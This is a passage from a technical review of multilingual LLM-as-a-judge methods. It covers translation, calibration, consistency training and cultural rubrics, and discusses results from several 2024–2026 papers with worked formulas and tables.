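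The shift affects the finding that models endorsed limits on rights slightly more in Zulu than in English, since some of that difference may come from translation. The check could also miss disagreements in the other languages, because two judges can give the same number of 2s and 4s but to different answers, and Jensen–Shannon divergence wouldn't show it. Without scores from Zulu speakers, it is also unclear whether the original-language scores were better than the scores of the translations.

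### Giving the judge an English reference

English reference anchoring lets a judge score an answer without translating it. In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (2024), Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B into a judge called Hercule. It reads a prompt and an answer in Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu or Urdu, along with a rubric and a model answer in English. It then writes feedback in English and gives a score from 1 to 5. For training, GPT-4o translated 100,000 English examples into each language.

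The test set had 500 prompts. GPT-4o wrote answers meant to earn each score, and the researchers checked them. GPT-4o then translated the answers, and human translators corrected the translations but were told not to fix the mistakes in weak answers. Hercule's agreement with the intended scores averaged 0.73 (weighted kappa), against 0.64 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. A version of Hercule trained without reference answers scored between 0.63 and 0.68, depending on the language. The researchers tried a translated reference only in French, where it did no better than the English one (0.73 against 0.75). So a developer can reuse English references, which are easier to find and take up fewer tokens than text in Indian scripts.

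Doddapaneni and colleagues also had native speakers score models' answers to 100 prompts in each of four languages. Hercule's scores correlated better with the speakers' scores than GPT-4o's did in Bengali (0.42 against 0.37), Telugu (0.74 against 0.62) and Urdu (0.78 against 0.67), but worse in Hindi (0.53 against 0.61).

An English reference answer works well for questions that have the same right answer everywhere. For other questions, it can lead the judge to grade by one culture's norms. If the reference answer to the Japanese wedding question recommends the couple's registry, the judge will probably mark down an answer that recommends an envelope of cash, even if the judge reads Japanese well. Even on maths and logic, where a reference should help most, Hercule sometimes ignored the reference and solved the problem itself. Its solutions were usually right in German and French but often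 wrong in low-resource languages.

In *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mohammadkhani and Beigy, 2025), the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, writes a checklist from English translations of the prompt and the answers, then gives its verdict on the original text. On the reasoning questions in MM-Eval, a multilingual test for judges, it picked the better answer 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the same model without the checklist. Most of the gain probably came from the checklist rather than the translation, because accuracy also rose from 67% to 77% on the English questions, which needed no translation. On chat questions the average gain was only 3 points, and German accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Comparing two answers takes about eight model calls and three translations, while the model without a checklist needs one call.

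### What translation removes and what it costs

Translation hides errors that the judge should notice. A Korean answer that addresses a customer too casually can look the same in English as a polite one. Egyptian Arabic and Modern Standard Arabic answers can become the same English sentence, even if the user asked for the dialect. A good translator will turn ungrammatical Swahili into smooth English, and may replace the name of a local dish or ceremony with a vague equivalent. If the answer to a Swahili prompt is already in English, the judge can't tell that it is in the wrong language. A policy trained on these grades would have no incentive to fix its grammar or stop replying in English. Checking the language before translating would catch some wrong-language answers, though detectors make mistakes on mixed-language text.

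The translator can also add errors or correct them, and correcting them makes an answer look better than it is. The usual safeguards are limited. In *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, GPT-5 and Qwen checked whether a sample of translations kept the original meaning, but a translation can pass that check and still lose the original's politeness.

How much computation translation adds depends on the judge. Yin's translation model wrote about 280 tokens for each Chinese or mixed version of a prompt and its two answers. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote about 55 tokens per verdict and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 515, so translating each pair would make the total output about six times as long with GPT-4.1 Mini but only about one and a half times as long with Gemini. A scalar reward model writes no text, so translation would account for most of the computation. For DPO, a developer has to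 translate each answer only once, but online reinforcement learning produces new answers at every step. If GRPO samples eight answers per prompt, the translator has to process all eight before the reward model can score any of them.

Translation is therefore most useful when the better answer is better for a reason that translation preserves, such as getting a calculation right, following an instruction or not containing a threat. The language also has to be one that the translator handles well and the judge does not. This rules out languages like Zulu, at least with the translation system that Samway and colleagues used, and means that translation adds little in languages the judge already reads well. The judge should read the original when assessing tone, fluency, dialect and local customs. A developer who needs to assess both correctness and style can grade correctness on the translation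 and style on the original, or combine verdicts from several languages, though this takes more model calls.

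## Making verdicts agree across languages

Combining verdicts from several languages is worthwhile only if the verdicts differ, and they often do. In *How Reliable Is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Fu and Liu compared LLM judges' verdicts across 25 languages and found low agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. They suggested using an ensemble, which merges several verdicts into one.

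How much disagreement a kappa of 0.3 represents depends on how often verdicts would match by chance:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C),

where P is the share of pairs of verdicts that match and C is the share that would match by chance. If a judge approves half of all answers, C is 50%, and a kappa of 0.3 means that two languages give the same verdict 65% of the time. If it approves 95% of them, C is about 90%, and the same kappa means 93%.

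### Sending conflicting verdicts back to the judge

*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) reports that a majority vote across a judge's verdicts in different languages can be worse than using one language. The paper's alternative, SEMJ, shows the judge its conflicting verdicts and prompts it to judge again.

The judge first translates an item into other languages, which gives four versions. It marks the answer in each version as correct or incorrect and gives a reason. SEMJ then calculates the share of language pairs whose verdicts match:

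a = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ 1[yᵢ = yⱼ], summed over all pairs i < j.

K is the number of versions, yᵢ is the verdict in language i, and 1[yᵢ = yⱼ] is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. If the agreement score a is above 0.8, the process stops. Otherwise the judge receives the earlier verdicts, reasons and agreement score, and judges every version again, for up to three more rounds. Four versions make six pairs, so a unanimous verdict scores 1, a 3–1 split scores 0.5 and a 2–2 split scores 0.33, which means only a unanimous verdict passes the 0.8 threshold.

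SEMJ takes eight model calls, including translations, if the languages agree immediately and 20 if it runs all three extra rounds, while an ordinary judge takes one. Fu and Lu suggest using SEMJ's output to fine-tune a judge that needs only one call, but they don't report building one.

They tested SEMJ on multiple-choice questions recast as true-or-false items. In one item from Wino-X, a bag rips when a boy puts a toy in it "because it was too flimsy". They gave the judge either "the bag" or "the toy" as the proposed answer, with equal probability, and it had to say whether that answer was correct, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B.

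| Test | Single verdict | Vote across languages | Reconsidering in one language | SEMJ | Kappa, single verdict → SEMJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 60.7% | 63.4% | 0.405 → 0.447 |
| Wino-X (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 72.9% | 0.215 → 0.392 |
| Wino-X (translation) | 49.0% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 50.4% | 0.256 → 0.316 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 78.8% | 0.239 → 0.321 |
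| Belebele (reading) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 0.198 → 0.218 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam knowledge) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% | 0.553 → 0.574 |

Voting across languages reduced accuracy on XCOPA and Wino-X to chance. A majority vote can be less accurate than the average language when correct majorities are nearly unanimous and wrong ones are narrow, because each narrow wrong majority overrules many languages that had the right answer. Ties may also have contributed, since an even number of votes can split equally.

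SEMJ beat the single verdict on all six tests, by 3.7 points on average. But asking the judge to reconsider in one language added 1.4 points, so more than a third of the gain may come from judging again. The largest gain, six points on Wino-X, is one of the least certain because it amounts to only about five of the test's 84 items per language. On the translation test, no method did better than chance.

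Fu and Lu argue that different languages contain complementary signals about the right answer. Their evidence includes an oracle test, which counts an item as solved if the judge gets it right in at least one of K languages. The score rose faster when they added languages than when they repeated attempts in one language. On a true-or-false question, though, whenever two verdicts disagree, one of them must be right. A judge that tossed a coin in each of four languages would solve 94% of items. The oracle test therefore shows that verdicts vary more between languages than between attempts, but not that the languages contribute different knowledge. SEMJ's lead over reconsidering in one language is better evidence that they do.

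Reconsidering can also make a right verdict wrong. When the languages partly disagreed, the judge changed 18% of its verdicts after one round, and 12% were corrections. If both figures are shares of all verdicts in that group, the remaining 6% went from right to wrong. This seems to have happened in one example published as a successful repair. The judge was told that a candle's flame had gone out and asked whether "I blew on the wick" was an effect of this. In Vietnamese, it answered no, because blowing would be a cause. After it saw an Italian verdict that blowing can put out a flame, it changed its answer to yes, which matched the label. As the question is worded, the first answer was right, so the label is wrong.

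The judge's accuracy on XCOPA peaked at three rounds, but its consistency, measured by kappa, kept rising through five.

SEMJ also helped stronger judges. On XStoryCloze, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 96.9%, and its kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.36. Fu and Lu probably calculated kappa on whether each verdict was right, because these values are too low for the true-or-false verdicts themselves. A judge that is right 94.6% of the time must give matching verdicts in two languages at least 89% of the time, which means a kappa of at least 0.78 when half the items are true. If kappa was calculated on correctness, chance agreement is about 90%, and a kappa of 0.29 means that two languages match on about 93% of items. Fu and Lu took the measure from Fu and Liu's 2025 work, so the kappa of 0.3 reported there may also make judges seem less consistent than they are.

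### Correcting scores by subtracting averages

Some disagreements arise because a judge scores more generously in some languages than in others, and a developer can correct these without rerunning the judge. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) proposes a correction that needs scores from several judges but no human labels. Six LLMs scored the same software, written by AI agents for 55 tasks, using judging prompts in eight languages. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored the software 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 did in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. Seven of the 15 pairs of judges changed order between at least two languages.

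The correction splits the average score M(ℓ, b) that judge b gives in language ℓ into four parts:

M(ℓ, b) = m + a(b) + g(ℓ) + d(ℓ, b).

Here m is the overall average, a(b) is how generous the judge is in general, g(ℓ) is a shift that all judges share in that language, and d(ℓ, b) is how far this judge departs from the others in this language. The departures sum to zero across judges and across languages, and so do the a(b) and the g(ℓ). Averaging over languages therefore leaves m + a(b) for each judge, and averaging over judges leaves m + g(ℓ) for each language. Subtracting both averages from M removes m twice, so the formula adds it back once:

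d(ℓ, b) = M(ℓ, b) − judge average − language average + overall average.

Statisticians call this double-centering. The calibrator then subtracts d(ℓ, b) from every score that judge b gives in language ℓ. Suppose three judges score the same answers in three languages.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Language average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Hindi | 64 | 66 | 50 | 60 |
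| Swahili | 52 | 54 | 56 | 54 |
| Judge average | 64 | 60 | 56 | 60 |

A different judge is the most generous in each language. Judge A's departure in English is 76 − 64 − 66 + 60 = 6, so the calibrator subtracts 6 points from its English scores. Repeating this for every judge and language gives the corrected averages.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Language average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76 − 6 = 70 | 60 + 6 = 66 | 62 − 0 = 62 | 66 |
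| Hindi | 64 − 0 = 64 | 66 − 6 = 60 | 50 + 6 = 56 | 60 |
| Swahili | 52 + 6 = 58 | 54 − 0 = 54 | 56 − 6 = 50 | 54 |

The judges now come in the same order in every language, but each still scores English 12 points above Swahili. If the answers are equally good, that gap is a language offset, and double-centering can't detect it because all the judges share it. Much of the offset Zhou and colleagues measured was shared in this way. Subtracting each judge's average in each language, as they did, removes it but assumes the translations are as good as the originals.

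| Error | Double-centering | Subtracting each judge's average in each language |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores Swahili lower than the others do | Evens out the judges | Removes it |
| Every judge scores Swahili too low | Leaves it | Removes it if the content is equally good in every language |
| A judge misgrades one kind of task, only in Swahili | Corrects the average and shifts scores on other tasks | Corrects the average and shifts scores on other tasks |
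| A judge prefers the worse of two Swahili answers | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Every judge applies American customs to a Japanese wedding | Leaves it | Leaves it |

The calibrator evens out differences between judges without identifying which judge is wrong. If only judge A makes a mistake, scoring Swahili 9 points too low, the calibrator raises A's Swahili scores by 4 points and lowers B's and C's by 2 each, although B and C were accurate.

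Mahmood and colleagues measured success with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two languages put the judges in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. On tasks not used to estimate the correction, tau rose from 0.650 to 0.902. A rise was expected because the method is designed to impose one order, but its size shows that each judge's departures from that order are fairly stable across tasks. Every judge scored the same software, so a higher average means only a more generous judge, not a better one, although Mahmood and colleagues describe a(b) as the judge's skill.

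Mahmood and colleagues also tested the calibrator on M-RewardBench, where five judges scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 5 and the panel chose the answer with the higher average. On 700 pairs in seven languages, the panel's agreement with the benchmark's labels rose from 68.7% to 76.6%. The correction as described can't have caused this gain, because the judges' departures in a language sum to zero. Subtracting them leaves the panel's average unchanged on every pair, just as the language averages in the example stayed at 66, 60 and 54. The rise may come from ties, which were counted as disagreements with the label, since tiny rounding errors in the subtraction could turn ties into wins.

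The calibrator is cheap, at an estimated $195 for the 105,000 scores in the M-RewardBench test, but it needs enough tasks to give reliable estimates. With 55 tasks, the margin of error was about 10 points, so GPT-4o's departure of −20.6 in Spanish is clearly real, but GPT-5.4's +8.4 in Swahili may be due to chance. The calibrator also needs scores in every language it corrects. When the researchers left one language out of the calibration, its agreement with the others rose only from 0.649 to 0.740.

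### Penalizing inconsistency during training

Training can also discourage a reward model from giving different scores to the same content. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, did this with paraphrases rather than translations. For each answer y with a human score s, Llama 3 70B wrote a paraphrase ỹ, and the reward model r learned to minimize

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

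The first term is the usual squared error against the human score, and the second, weighted by α, penalizes any difference between the reward model's scores for an answer and its paraphrase. Suppose people gave an answer a 3, and the reward model gives the answer 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.6. With α at 10, the value Wu and colleagues used, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 3.6, so training pushes the model almost entirely toward closing the gap between its two scores.

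They tested the result on RewardBench, a standard English benchmark, and on altered versions of its items, including paraphrases, versions with typos, and text translated into Spanish and back.

| Type of item | Original items, standard → penalized | Altered items, standard → penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
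| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty made the reward model less accurate on the original items and, except on safety, more accurate on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model, and in some runs they fine-tuned that language model on the chosen answers. Llama 3 70B preferred the answers chosen with the penalized reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B had also written the training paraphrases, so an independent judge's preferences would be better evidence.

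Replacing the paraphrase with a translation would directly penalize a reward model's language offset, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not do. But it would also train the model to score a clumsy Swahili translation as highly as the fluent English original, which could strengthen the bias towards translationese. Wu and colleagues did not train on translations.

Other consistency methods train only a policy, and no judge is involved. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, aimed to make a model refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. They measured how strongly a model π favours a safe answer y⁺ over an unsafe one y⁻:

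G = (1/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (1/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x),

where |y| is the length of an answer. They call G the reward gap, although it comes from the policy's own probabilities rather than from a reward model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, and harmful requests succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% in Swahili. MPO minimizes

(β G_target − G_English)² + ‖h − h_ref‖².

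G_English comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a scaling constant. The second term keeps the model's internal representation of English prompts (h) close to the original (h_ref) to preserve English performance.

Zhao and colleagues trained on only 100 English pairs and their machine translations into six languages. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, the average attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, and the rate in Swahili fell from 37.8% to 10.8%. DPO on the same data reduced the average to 14.7%, and the best of the other methods reduced it to 11.5%. GPT-4o decided which attacks had succeeded, so these rates also depend on an LLM judge. Accuracy rose from 40.1% to 44.7% on multilingual maths questions but fell from 45.4% to 44.7% on multilingual exam questions. Using English as the standard is reasonable for harmful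 requests, because instructions for building a bomb are as dangerous in Swahili as in English.

Penalized consistency optimization (PCO) makes a policy's whole distribution of answers agree across languages. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), Liu, Qi and colleagues start from the original model ρ. For a Swahili prompt x, they define ρ̃(y | x) as the probability of getting answer y by translating the prompt into English, letting ρ answer, and translating the answer back. The new policy π minimizes

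KL( π(· | x) ‖ ρ(· | x) ) − β E[ log ρ̃(y | x) ], with y drawn from π.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the original model, and the second term rewards answers that the model would also have given in English. English prompts get the same treatment in reverse. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · ρ̃(y | x)^β.

Suppose an exam question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 90% in English but 40% in Swahili. With β at 1, the right answer gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the wrong one gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so after rescaling the right answer has a probability of 86% in both languages. The result favors the answer from the language in which the model is more confident. This helps if the model is more confident when it is right, as Qwen2.5-14B was on exam questions. Its answers had an average entropy (a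 measure of uncertainty) of 0.41 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong.

Training directly on PCO requires generating new answers at every step. Liu and colleagues therefore mostly used direct consistency optimization (DCO), a version that takes less compute and fits the model to the target distribution on a fixed set of parallel questions. They compared it with CALM, an earlier method that trains the model to prefer the majority answer across languages. The table shows the changes, in points, after training on exam questions in 12 languages. Consistency measures how similarly the model ranks the possible answers in two languages.

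| Model | CALM, consistency | CALM, accuracy outside English | DCO, consistency | DCO, accuracy outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.2 | +4.1 | +10.6 | +9.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +3.0 | 0.0 | +6.5 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.3 | −1.1 | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | +1.4 | −2.1 | +5.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 | −5.0 | +9.4 | +7.6 |

Majority voting was as unreliable for producing training labels as it was for judging. It raised consistency in all five models but lowered accuracy outside English in three of them, whereas DCO raised both consistency and accuracy outside English.

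How well DCO works depends on which language moves. Liu and colleagues trained a model on English and Swahili with three settings of β.

| Setting | Consistency (49.4 before training) | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili moves towards English | 56.6 | About the same | +4.2 |
| Both move equally | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English moves towards Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |

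The most consistent model also lost the most accuracy, so a developer who chose the setting by consistency alone would choose the worst one. Using the best setting required knowing in advance that the model is better in English.

DCO could in principle train an LLM judge too, because choosing between answers A and B is much like answering a multiple-choice question, but Liu and colleagues used it only to train policies.

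### When verdicts should differ

These methods all assume that the same content deserves the same verdict in every language, which is right for arithmetic. If a judge accepts a proof in French and rejects its faithful translation in Thai, one of the verdicts is wrong, and Thai speakers shouldn't get worse grading than French speakers.

PCO can be wrong for the Japanese wedding question. Suppose a model puts 90% on the couple's registry and 10% on the envelope of cash when asked in English, and 40% on the registry and 60% on cash when asked in Japanese. These are the same numbers as in the exam example, so PCO puts 86% on the registry in both languages. Training improves consistency but changes the Japanese answer from right to wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that strict enforcement could erase legitimate differences between languages and cultures.

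Translation changed the question here, because the Japanese version implied that the wedding was in Japan and the English one didn't. Similarly, someone who asks which number to call for an ambulance should be told 119 if they ask in Japanese and usually 911 if they ask in American English. If the question says "in Japan", the answer is 119 in every language, and a judge that changes its verdict is making a mistake. A developer can therefore often write the place into the prompt and then require consistent verdicts, even on cultural questions.

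Even then, English may be the wrong language to copy. In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026), Guo, Wakaki and colleagues give a question about Greek etiquette that a model answered correctly in Arabic but with common misconceptions in English and Chinese. They also tested MPO on CARE, a set of culturally specific questions. Matching English had little effect on the scores, which went from 32.2 to 31.9 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 49.9 to 49.0 for Gemma 3 4B, and from 17.5 to 17.7 for Llama 3.2 1B.

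Guo and colleagues instead had the policy answer each question in several languages and learn which languages earned the highest rewards for each topic and region. This raised Qwen's score on CARE to 34.6. Llama scored 18.6, below the 20.2 it reached with ordinary GRPO, which answered only in the language of the question. Choosing the language for each question therefore isn't reliably better, at least in models this small.

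Naming the place in the prompt doesn't help when people there disagree, as people in Zhang and colleagues' survey did about values. It also doesn't help with a quality that exists in only one of the languages. For example, a Korean verdict on the politeness of a verb ending has no English equivalent, because English verb endings don't mark politeness.

A developer could decide how much consistency to require by having native speakers of several languages judge the same translated pairs. If Korean and Swahili speakers choose the same answer on 80% of pairs, and the judge's verdicts in the two languages match on 95%, then the judge must contradict one group or the other on at least 15% of pairs. Some of these contradictions may be noise, so the developer would also need to measure agreement among speakers of the same language.

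## Local rubrics and cultural context in the judge's prompt

A developer who knows where Korean and Swahili verdicts should differ still has to get the judge to apply those differences. The easiest way is to change the judge's instructions without changing its weights. This needs no training data and only makes each prompt somewhat longer.

"Localization" can refer to any of four changes that developers make to the judge's prompt. Suppose the English rubric contains the criterion "The suggested gift suits the occasion", and the question is the Japanese one about a colleague's wedding.

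| Change | What the judge might read | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the rubric | The same criterion in Japanese | No new information |
| Rewriting the criteria for a locale | "The answer recommends cash in a ceremonial envelope, in an amount that does not divide evenly by two" | The local norm |
| Naming a cultural persona | "You are a Japanese adult who has attended many weddings in Japan" | A cue to use what the judge already knows about Japan |
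| Supplying local examples | Answers to similar questions, with grades from Japanese raters | The raters' standard, by demonstration |

Rewriting the criteria takes the most work, because someone has to know the local norm and write it down for every topic. Giving the judge a persona takes one sentence, but it can't supply knowledge the judge lacks.

### Translating the rubric

Companies that operate in Korean often write their rubrics in Korean because the staff who maintain them work in Korean. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether the rubric's language changes an AI judge's verdicts. It used 12 criteria for how a helper should behave in an emotional support conversation, such as asking about the person's situation before giving advice. Each criterion was written in two pairs of equivalent forms, one affirmative and negated, the other with a condition and with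 an exception. Six low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged 60 real conversations translated into Korean and 144 short invented ones, with the rubric and instructions in Korean or in English.

Judges from different companies agreed with each other less when using Korean rubrics (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.687) than when using English ones (0.745). The gap was small for affirmative criteria on the real conversations (0.752 against 0.766) and large for negated criteria on the invented ones (0.505 against 0.784). In one case, the Korean rule was that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized, but marked the rule as violated.

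Because the forms came in pairs with the same meaning, Han and Kim could also count how often a judge contradicted itself. Judges did so on 14% to 15% of the pairs with Korean rubrics and 11% to 12% with English rubrics. Adding one good and one bad example to each criterion raised agreement on negated criteria in both languages but did not change the gap between them.

A developer can easily act on this by writing Korean criteria as affirmative statements. It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. Claude wrote all the criteria and translations, and no person reviewed them before the test, so some of the gap may come from awkward Korean. The six judges also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before answering, gave contradictory verdicts on only 3.5% of the affirmative–negated pairs with Korean rubrics and on none with English ones,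 though about a tenth of its verdicts in the study were missing.

Han and Kim measured consistency and had no human labels. Mehrabi and colleagues compared judges with people and found that the best language for the instructions depended on the judge, so a developer can't assume that translating the rubric will help.

The language of the judge's instructions can have a large effect when the judge is an agent that opens files and checks requirements one by one. In *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had GPT-4o check the same software for 20 programming tasks. The requirements were in Hindi or Arabic, and only the language of the judge's instructions changed. The judge marked 42.8% of the Hindi requirements as satisfied with Hindi instructions and 23.2% with English instructions. In Arabic, the language of the instructions made almost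 no difference (23.7% against 24.1%).

It's unclear which Hindi figure is more accurate, because Mahmood and colleagues report no human verdicts on the software in this comparison. GPT-4o passed 44.7% of requirements when everything was in English (on a larger set of 55 tasks), but this is only weak evidence that the Hindi instructions worked better. GPT-4o may be lenient, since its English scores were far above GPT-5.4's in the comparison of judges described earlier.

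*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual version of a test for AI agents, uses a better design. The paper found that the original judge prompts made assumptions that hold only for English, which made them unsound for translated content. The researchers rewrote the prompts, tried the old and new versions with two judge models, and compared all four combinations with majority verdicts from people. This separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model. The new prompts preserved agreement with people in English and carried over to the other languages. The rewriting removed English assumptions but did not add any culture's norms.

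### Naming the culture

A cultural persona should help if judges know local norms but apply American ones by default. The labels collected for *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) could test this. The paper covers six kinds of risky behaviour by AI models, including political bias, implicit stereotyping and delusional sycophancy (encouraging a user's false beliefs), with 11 questions about borderline cases. One question is whether helping with a practical task counts as endorsing the belief behind it.

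Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the questions into 372 short scenes in English, 31 set in each of 12 countries. In one, an AI model rejects *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation for illness, as a medical cause but agrees to help keep a log that includes it. At least five people affiliated with each country then judged whether the AI showed the behaviour, partly showed it or did not.

The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one of the 11 questions. For example, annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria labelled some answers as stereotyping, while annotators elsewhere labelled theirs as partly so or not at all. However, each country's annotators saw only their own country's scenes, so the differences could come from the annotators' norms or from what Claude happened to write for each country. Separating the two would require people from several countries to judge the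 same scene.

Four LLM judges labelled the same scenes. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most with the majority in each country, with a weighted kappa of 0.633, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 0.631, which matched the majority label on 67.7% of scenes. Ayad and colleagues conclude that judges tend towards one typical view and vary less between countries than people do. They did not report a comparison of the same judge with and without an instruction naming the annotators' country, so their results don't show whether such an instruction would fix this.

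They did vary the cultural setting of the test itself. In their main experiment, Gemini 3 Flash scored the behaviour of 13 models from 1 to 10, in conversations with and without a specified country. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 for political bias with no country and 2.72 across the 12 countries. But the conversations changed too. Without a country they tended to be about American conservatives and progressives, while non-Western settings raised religious and colonial issues. The score may have fallen because the model behaved differently on different topics, and the comparison doesn't show that the judge became more accurate. Each score without a country also came from only nine conversations, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap excluded zero in only 14 of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour.

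A persona also assumes that a country has a shared view to imitate. Agreement between annotators from the same country was only 0.28 overall (weighted kappa), ranging from 0.543 in Nigeria to 0.103 in France. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of what that does to the labels. If pairs of raters agree at κ, the average ratings of two separate groups of n raters should correlate at about

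R = nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ).

With five raters, R is 0.86 in Nigeria and 0.36 in France. Another five French annotators could easily have produced different majority labels, and no prompt can make a judge match labels that other French people wouldn't reproduce. Ayad and colleagues found that the judges matched human labels best in the countries where annotators agreed with one another.

Research cited in *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) gives another reason to doubt personas, whether in a single judge or on a panel. Models answering values surveys drifted towards a "global average" culture even when the prompt asked them to reason from a particular one. Vo and Koyejo caution that the survey format may cause part of this drift. The finding also concerns models' own answers, and a model could still judge other people's answers by local norms.

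### Telling the judge what a cultural error looks like

Cultural judgment is easier to test when people have marked exactly what is wrong with an answer. *JuICE* (2026) did this for 1,050 answers about life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. The answers were stories, creative ideas and advice. Two native speakers and two LLMs marked errors in each answer. Native speakers then checked the marks, and the dataset kept only the 7,470 errors confirmed by everyone who checked them.

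The researchers call an error thin if it is on the surface or easy to verify, such as a grammatical mistake or a wrong fact about a festival. Thick errors need interpretation. For example, one story presents the scent of jasmine as peaceful, though many Indonesians associate it with funerals and spirits. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, 39.1% of those Gemini 3 Pro found, and 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found.

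They then asked ten newer or smaller models to find the errors. They counted a judge's mark as correct if it overlapped enough with an error in the dataset. Precision is the share of the judge's marks that were correct, recall is the share of the errors it found, and F1 combines the two. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a precision of 0.46, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.51. Among the six best judges, recall ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 for factual errors about a culture but only from 0.19 to 0.31 for missing cultural context.

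In a simpler test, the judge had to say whether a given sentence contained an error. The prompt told it to infer the culture from the question and evaluate the sentence from that culture's perspective, which is close to giving it a persona. Claude Opus 4.7 found only 24% of the faulty sentences. The test had no version without this instruction, so the instruction may have helped a little, but it was not enough to make the judge reliable.

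The team also tested whether Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the comparison, would do better if its prompt included definitions of seven types of cultural and linguistic error, examples of each type, or both. The figures are averages over four versions of each prompt.

| Added to the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.598 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Examples of thin errors only | 0.580 | 0.339 | 0.426 |
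| Definitions | 0.549 | 0.367 | 0.438 |
| Examples of all seven types | 0.521 | 0.379 | 0.435 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.441 |

The judge found more errors but also raised more false alarms, and F1 barely changed. The largest F1 gain, 0.010, is smaller than the variation between versions of the same prompt. Recall rose more for thick errors (6.8 points) than for thin ones (4.5 points). With Gemini 3.1 Pro, recall for thick cultural errors rose by 12 points on average, but F1 fell slightly. Giving the judge only examples of thin errors lowered recall in four of the five thick categories.

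Some of the false alarms may be real errors, because the dataset leaves out any error that the checkers disputed. A second native speaker upheld only 64% of the errors that the first had marked in the American answers, compared with 87% in the Bengali ones. The guided judge's precision is therefore probably higher than measured. Still, a longer list of possible errors is most useful when a native speaker will review it. If the judge's marks feed directly into a reward, every false alarm lowers the score of a good answer.

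The case for local examples assumes that Korean examples help most with Korean answers. The experiment does not show whether this is true, because its examples came from several countries and languages.

### Checklists and written norms

In checklist engineering, the method of Mohammadkhani and Beigy, the judge writes its own criteria for each answer. It first reduces the prompt and the answer to outlines. It then writes one checklist from the full answer and the outline of the prompt, and another from the full prompt and the outline of the answer. Hiding different details each time is meant to make the two checklists cover different things.

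The method also improved the judging of literary translations, which depends more on style than the reasoning and chat tasks described earlier. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between Qwen2.5-7B's scores and student ratings rose from 0.17 to 0.38, the same as GPT-4o's. M-Prometheus 7B, a model of similar size trained as a judge, reached 0.43. Mohammadkhani and Beigy took the baseline scores from another paper, so differences in the basic prompt may explain part of the gain.

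These criteria are specific to each answer but not to a culture. A judge without knowledge of Japanese wedding envelopes is unlikely to put them on its checklist. If the answer recommends the couple's registry, the checklist will probably include how clearly the answer explains the registry. Training can teach a model to write more local criteria, but a prompt alone relies on the model's existing knowledge.

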